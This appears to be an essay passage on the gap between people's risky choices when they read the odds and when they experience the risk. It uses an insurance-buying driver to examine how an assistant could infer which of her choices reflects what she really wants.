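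According to Aydogan and Gao, Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv (2011) found that people who learned the odds by sampling were more pessimistic than people who read them, and that the samplers still overweighted small chances, though less than the readers did. Cubitt and colleagues treat this result as free of sampling error, but Barron and Ursino say the study did not account for it. Cubitt and colleagues' test of ambiguity was cleaner because two groups saw the same 40 cards and the same record, and only one group knew that the cards were the whole deck. The group that didn't know gave most chances slightly less weight, but none of the differences was significant.

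Ambiguity aversion also contradicts half of the evidence. It makes every gamble with unknown odds less attractive, which could explain why samplers pass up a 10 percent chance of 32. It can't explain why most of the Technion samplers, who didn't know the odds, took an 80 percent chance of 4 over a sure 3, while most of the readers, who knew them, declined it.

Experience may reduce ambiguity aversion itself. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reviews three studies in which people who sampled an ambiguous option showed less aversion than people usually do when they read about one. But it notes that each draw in those studies had a clear outcome, and that in two of them people could learn the odds by drawing often enough. Sampling may therefore have made the odds less ambiguous without changing how much people disliked ambiguity.

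Some experiments find the reverse gap, with samplers overweighting rare events more than readers do. Aydogan and Gao cite Glöckner and colleagues (2016) and Kellen and colleagues (2016), who both found a more pronounced inverse-S weighting curve after sampling. Klingebiel and Zhu point out that typical findings can reverse when both options are risky. Most of the classic problems pair a gamble with a sure amount, and a sampler doesn't know that the sure amount is sure. Someone who has drawn both 4 and 0 from one button may suspect that the other button, which has paid 3 every time, also has a zero in it. If they take the gamble for that reason, the experimenter records that they underweighted its rare zero, when they were giving weight to a zero that the other button didn't have.

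If so, studies that always include a sure option will exaggerate the underweighting. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average description–experience gap of 18.7 points when one option is safe and 7 points when both are risky, which fits this explanation. With feedback on the chosen option, the figures are 22.7 and 7.9.

Klingebiel and Zhu told their participants every possible outcome, which should have prevented this mistake, but their samplers still underweighted small chances. The weighting curve for the samplers was S-shaped, while the curve for participants who read the probabilities had the usual inverse S shape. Klingebiel and Zhu estimated these curves together with the rest of prospect theory from the choices alone, so some of the difference between the curves could come from utility, a confusion that the trade-off method avoids. The participants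 also decided when to stop drawing and never saw a complete deck, which is closer to how people usually learn about risks than emptying an urn. This difference in sampling may be why the results disagree with those of Aydogan and Gao and of Cubitt and colleagues.

These disagreements limit how far a learner can rely on a fixed correction. A learner that assumed every sampler underweights rare events by the amount found in the classic problems, and raised the weights to compensate, would overcorrect for people choosing between two risky options. Where the gap is reversed, it would push the estimate further from the truth.

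## Which choices show what a person wants

A full record of what a person saw and a good model of how they chose from it may still not show which risk preference a learner should act on. The same person may choose one way after reading the odds and another after experiencing the risk, so the learner needs a basis for favoring one choice over the other.

A driver has gone ten years without an accident and every year declines cover for damage to her own car. Drivers like her have a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that costs $10,000, so cover would save them $500 a year on average, and the insurer charges $600. About 60 percent of such drivers would go ten years without an accident, so her record is not unusual. The learner can infer that she doesn't know the odds, but not whether she would want the cover if she did. A risk-neutral driver who knew the odds would decline cover at $600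 but buy it at $450, so declining at $600 may be the right choice for our driver even if she does it only because she underestimates the risk.

### What she would choose on paper

One option is to show the driver the odds, ask her to choose, and treat her choice as her real preference. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2012) reproduces figures in which the typical person accepts a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $100. If that ratio held for larger sums, the driver would pay up to $800 for insurance, and the learner should buy it at $600.

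The same figures give a reason to doubt the answer. People would pay only $84 to escape a 95 percent chance of losing $100, which costs them $95 on average. A learner that copied both choices would buy overpriced cover against unlikely losses and turn down underpriced cover against likely ones. Peace of mind could be worth an extra $300 a year to the driver, but escaping a likely loss brings peace of mind too, and people won't pay even the average cost of that loss to escape it. Overweighting of small printed chances explains the pattern better than a taste for safety.

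In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky called the consequences of such departures from expected utility "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct them once they noticed them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that they offered no evidence for this, and suspects that the passage was a tactical concession to critics.

### What experience would teach her

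The economist Charles Plott considered practised choices better evidence of what people want than first reactions. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), people have coherent preferences but may not reveal them in an unfamiliar task. He thought their choices would come to reflect those preferences with enough incentive and experience.

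*Revisiting risk aversion* (Ert and Haruvy, 2017) reports a similar drift in the Holt–Laury task, a list of choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. In one version the safer gamble pays 12 or 10 tokens and the riskier one pays 22 or 0.5, and the chance of the higher payoff changes from row to row. A risk-neutral person takes the riskier gamble whenever that chance is at least 50 percent, while a risk-averse person needs a higher chance. People who repeated the task 200 times with feedback moved from risk aversion to risk neutrality. If the driver's discovered taste is also neutral, cover is worth $500 to her, and the learner should leave her uninsured if it costs $600.

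Ert and Haruvy conclude that either risk preferences change after a few experiences or the task measures something else. They show that a simple model of adaptation reproduces the drift in choices, but they don't claim to have identified anyone's true taste for risk.

Other experiments differ on whether experience brings choices closer to the standard theory. Aydogan and Gao cite several in which feedback or market experience did, whereas Sugden recalls that violations often persisted in the tests he and his colleagues ran around 2000. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students in Bari make risky choices before and after 24 unpaid practice rounds with dice. Under one method, a single pick from five even-chance gambles, the students took slightly more risk after practice. Under the other three there was no clear shift, and with price lists like Holt and Laury's,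 students who made mistakes in the practice rounds were more likely to end up more cautious. If practice had helped the students discover their tastes, the results shouldn't depend on the method used to measure them.

Feedback may also change people's attitudes to risk without teaching them anything. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, ran seven experiments with 540 people who always knew the odds. In the main design, people made each choice ten times in a row and saw the results in some blocks but not in others. They took more risks when they saw results, whether or not the gamble had the better average payoff. In four experiments, people knew beforehand whether they would see results, and the extra risk-taking appeared on the first choice, before they had seen any. Nasioulas and colleagues found the same general pattern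 in older data from 446 people. With feedback, risky choices rose from 38 to 42 percent, while people still picked the option with the better average about 65 percent of the time. Anyone who starts out cautious and then takes more risk, for whatever reason, will seem to be moving toward risk neutrality.

The driver has a more basic problem, because she gets only one round a year, and about 13 percent of drivers like her will go 40 years without an accident. Each practice round in the Holt–Laury task is informative, because the rows that separate a risk-neutral person from a cautious one have chances near one half. Hertwig gives examples of how experience like the driver's can affect people's choices. At least three million people live in the area that Vesuvius destroyed in the Bronze Age, and the authorities have found it very hard to move them, even with considerable incentives. People on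 flood plains who rely on their own experience have tended to refuse even subsidized flood insurance.

More rounds might not help if the driver relies on small samples. Suppose she lived through 200 years of driving on a simulator and then decided by recalling five of those years. She would decline cover 77 percent of the time, as in the earlier gamble with the same odds, whether it cost $50 or $1,900. It is hard to see a taste for risk in choices that depend so little on the price.

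### More than one answer

Perhaps people have no existing preference to discover, and form one when asked, from whatever the setting provides. The results of Nasioulas and colleagues fit this view. The researchers attribute the extra risk-taking partly to curiosity, when people see only the result of their own choice, and partly to anticipated regret, when they also see what the other option would have paid. Anticipated regret favors the option that usually turns out better. The driver finds out every year whether she needed the cover, and going without turns out better in 95 years out of 100. Somebody who hates paying for nothing may decline the cover for that reason, even when shown the odds.

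A learner built on this view would keep a separate model of her for each way she gets information. It could then predict that she will decline at renewal time and buy after reading a leaflet. But it couldn't recommend either choice, and if it also controls whether she gets the leaflet, it is in effect making the choice for her.

People's caution about even chances and the curvature of their utility hardly changed with how they learned the odds, so the view can be pushed too far. Their choices seem to be least stable for rare events, which are what insurance is for.

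Kahneman thought that people with conflicting answers could often say which answer was really theirs. Sugden prints a 2015 email exchange in which the two argued about this. Kahneman's example was an informal study in which people imagined losing either a theater ticket or the same amount of cash on the way to a show. People who first said they wouldn't replace the ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman concluded that people regard the broader view as closer to their "true self". He admitted that in other cases people confronted with their own inconsistency were dumbfounded.

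The learner could try this with the driver. It could ask her first about one year of cover and then about twenty. Over twenty years, cover costs $12,000, the expected losses are $10,000, and she has a 36 percent chance of no accident and a 26 percent chance of two or more. With other drivers it could reverse the order. If people revise their one-year answer after seeing the twenty-year question, but don't revise their twenty-year answer after seeing the one-year question, the twenty-year answer is better evidence of what they want. Sugden remains sceptical, because the method works only if people's judgments about which setting suits them are stable, and he doubts that they usually are.

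### Choices made with adequate information

Welfare economists have tried to build a standard that doesn't rely on a true self. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) call one option unambiguously chosen over another, roughly, if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose the driver would pay up to $100 for cover when she goes by her record, up to $500 after long practice and up to $800 when she reads the odds. By this criterion, cover is better for her at any price below $100 and worse at any price above $800. Between those prices her choices conflict, so the criterion gives no ranking.

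Bernheim and Rangel allow for principled refinements, and an obvious one is to discard choices made without adequate information. If we drop the choice based on her record, the undecided range shrinks to between $500 and $800, which still includes the actual price of $600.

Discarding choices also gives up some of the method's appeal. In a separate paper on behavioral welfare economics, Bernheim recommends the criterion because it respects choice directly and doesn't depend on assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. Anyone who discards the driver's choice is assuming that she wants to avoid average losses and has misjudged them. This is very plausible, but it is a judgment about her rather than a choice she made.

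That judgment can have large consequences. Barseghyan and colleagues imagine a market of households that face the same risk as our driver, a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000, in which half of the households would pay at least $1,500 for full cover. A household that would pay exactly $1,500 might know the odds and be very risk-averse, or it might believe the chance is 10 percent and be only mildly risk-averse. With the utility function in their example, the second household would pay only about $775 if it learned the true odds. If cover costs $1,000, both households buy it, but it leaves the first $500 better off and the second $225 worse off. Barseghyan and colleagues say that once an analyst knows that people misperceive a risk, the debate becomes whether to judge their welfare by their own beliefs or by more objective odds.

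It is also unclear whose odds should count as objective. The insurer's 5 percent is an average over many drivers. Suppose half of them have a 2 percent risk and the other half 8 percent. Ten clean years make it more likely that she belongs to the safer half, and lower her estimated risk to about 4.1 percent. Cover is then worth $408 a year on average, so a risk-neutral driver would be right to decline it at $450. Her clean record is evidence about her own risk that the insurer's average doesn't include, even if she reads far too much into it.

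The way a risk is presented also affects what people choose. A 5 percent chance a year is also a 40 percent chance over ten years. Both figures are accurate, but the second will probably sell more insurance. Whoever picks the figure therefore influences the choice, and the insurer, the driver and the designer of the assistant might all pick differently. Kahneman wanted the person making the choice to pick, which seems the best default here, but the driver can only pick from the versions she is shown.

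The learner could also look for the mistake in the driver's choices before correcting it. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices can reveal people's mistakes as well as their preferences, if the observer makes some modest assumptions. The learner could offer the driver a choice between $100 if she has an accident next year and a ticket that pays $100 with a known chance. If she finds the two equally good when the ticket has a 1 percent chance, she is treating an accident as a 1 percent risk. The prize is the same in both cases, so the curvature of her utility doesn't affect the comparison. But a dislike of unknown odds would make her belief look lower than it is, and she may not want to bet on her own accident. Even an accurate measure of her belief might not explain her choices, since the students at the Technion overestimated a rare loss and still chose as if it hardly counted.

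### Telling her and looking again

The simplest thing the learner can do is tell the driver the odds and see whether she changes her mind. What the learner should conclude depends on which choices it treats as evidence of what she wants.

| Choices the learner trusts | If she now buys at $600 | If she still declines |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on paper | She is risk-averse, so renew the cover every year | She is not risk-averse, so stop offering it |
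| Choices after long experience | Printed odds may have alarmed her, so wait and see if she keeps buying | This is what a risk-neutral driver would do |
| None above the others | Show her both answers and ask which she stands by | Both answers agree, so act on them |
| Choices with adequate information | Repeat the question in another format before relying on it | Check that she believed the figure and thinks it applies to her |

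A refusal is hard to interpret, because a person may read the odds and still decide by the outcomes she has experienced. *Experiences and Asset Price Dynamics* (Heinke, Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2022) describes a laboratory investment task in which people relied on experienced outcomes over the information they were given, even when that information was complete. However, *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, 2022) cites some studies with conflicting results.

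The learner can narrow down the explanations by changing the price. If the driver declines at $600 and buys at $450, she is behaving like a risk-neutral person who believes the 5 percent figure. If she declines at both, she may like the risk, or she may think she drives better than average or have forgotten the leaflet. The bet on an accident would help to distinguish these explanations and is worth trying before the learner records a taste for danger.

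### When she would rather not find out

The driver could have looked up the accident rate at any time in ten years. If she didn't want to spend an evening on it, that is a preference too, and a learner that treats all ignorance as an error will miss it.

Hertwig offers three explanations for why people in sampling experiments stop after so few draws. They may not realize how badly a small sample can mislead. They may be weighing the value of another draw against the time and effort. Or they may stop because of the amplification effect, which makes the choice look easier. People drew more when payoffs were higher, which gives the second explanation some support.

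To infer what the driver's time is worth from her failure to look up her risk, the learner has to know what she expected to find. Suppose cover costs $450, and she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. She expects to lose $140 a year, so she declines. Looking up her risk would change her mind only if it turned out to be 5 percent, and cover would then save her $50 a year on average. The search therefore seems worth $5 a year to her, and skipping it is reasonable if it takes half an hour. In fact her risk is 5 percent and the search is worth $50 a year. A learner that assumed she knew the search was worth that much would misjudge her taste for effort instead of her taste for risk, concluding that she values half an hour at more than $50 a year or doesn't care about money.

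Hertwig raises the related difficulty that working out the best moment to stop searching can take more knowledge than making the best choice. The driver can't know what a search is worth until she has done it.

An assistant can avoid much of this problem by doing the search itself. If she didn't search because of the effort, a one-sentence report solves that without overriding anything she wants. But she may refuse the report too. Under expected utility, free information can never make a choice worse by the person's own standards, so someone who refuses it probably doesn't trust the source or doesn't want to know. Some people would rather drive to work without knowing the odds of a crash. If she doesn't want to know, telling her anyway would go against a wish she has made quite clear. The assistant would then have to decide about the cover with no informed choice of hers to check its decision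 against.
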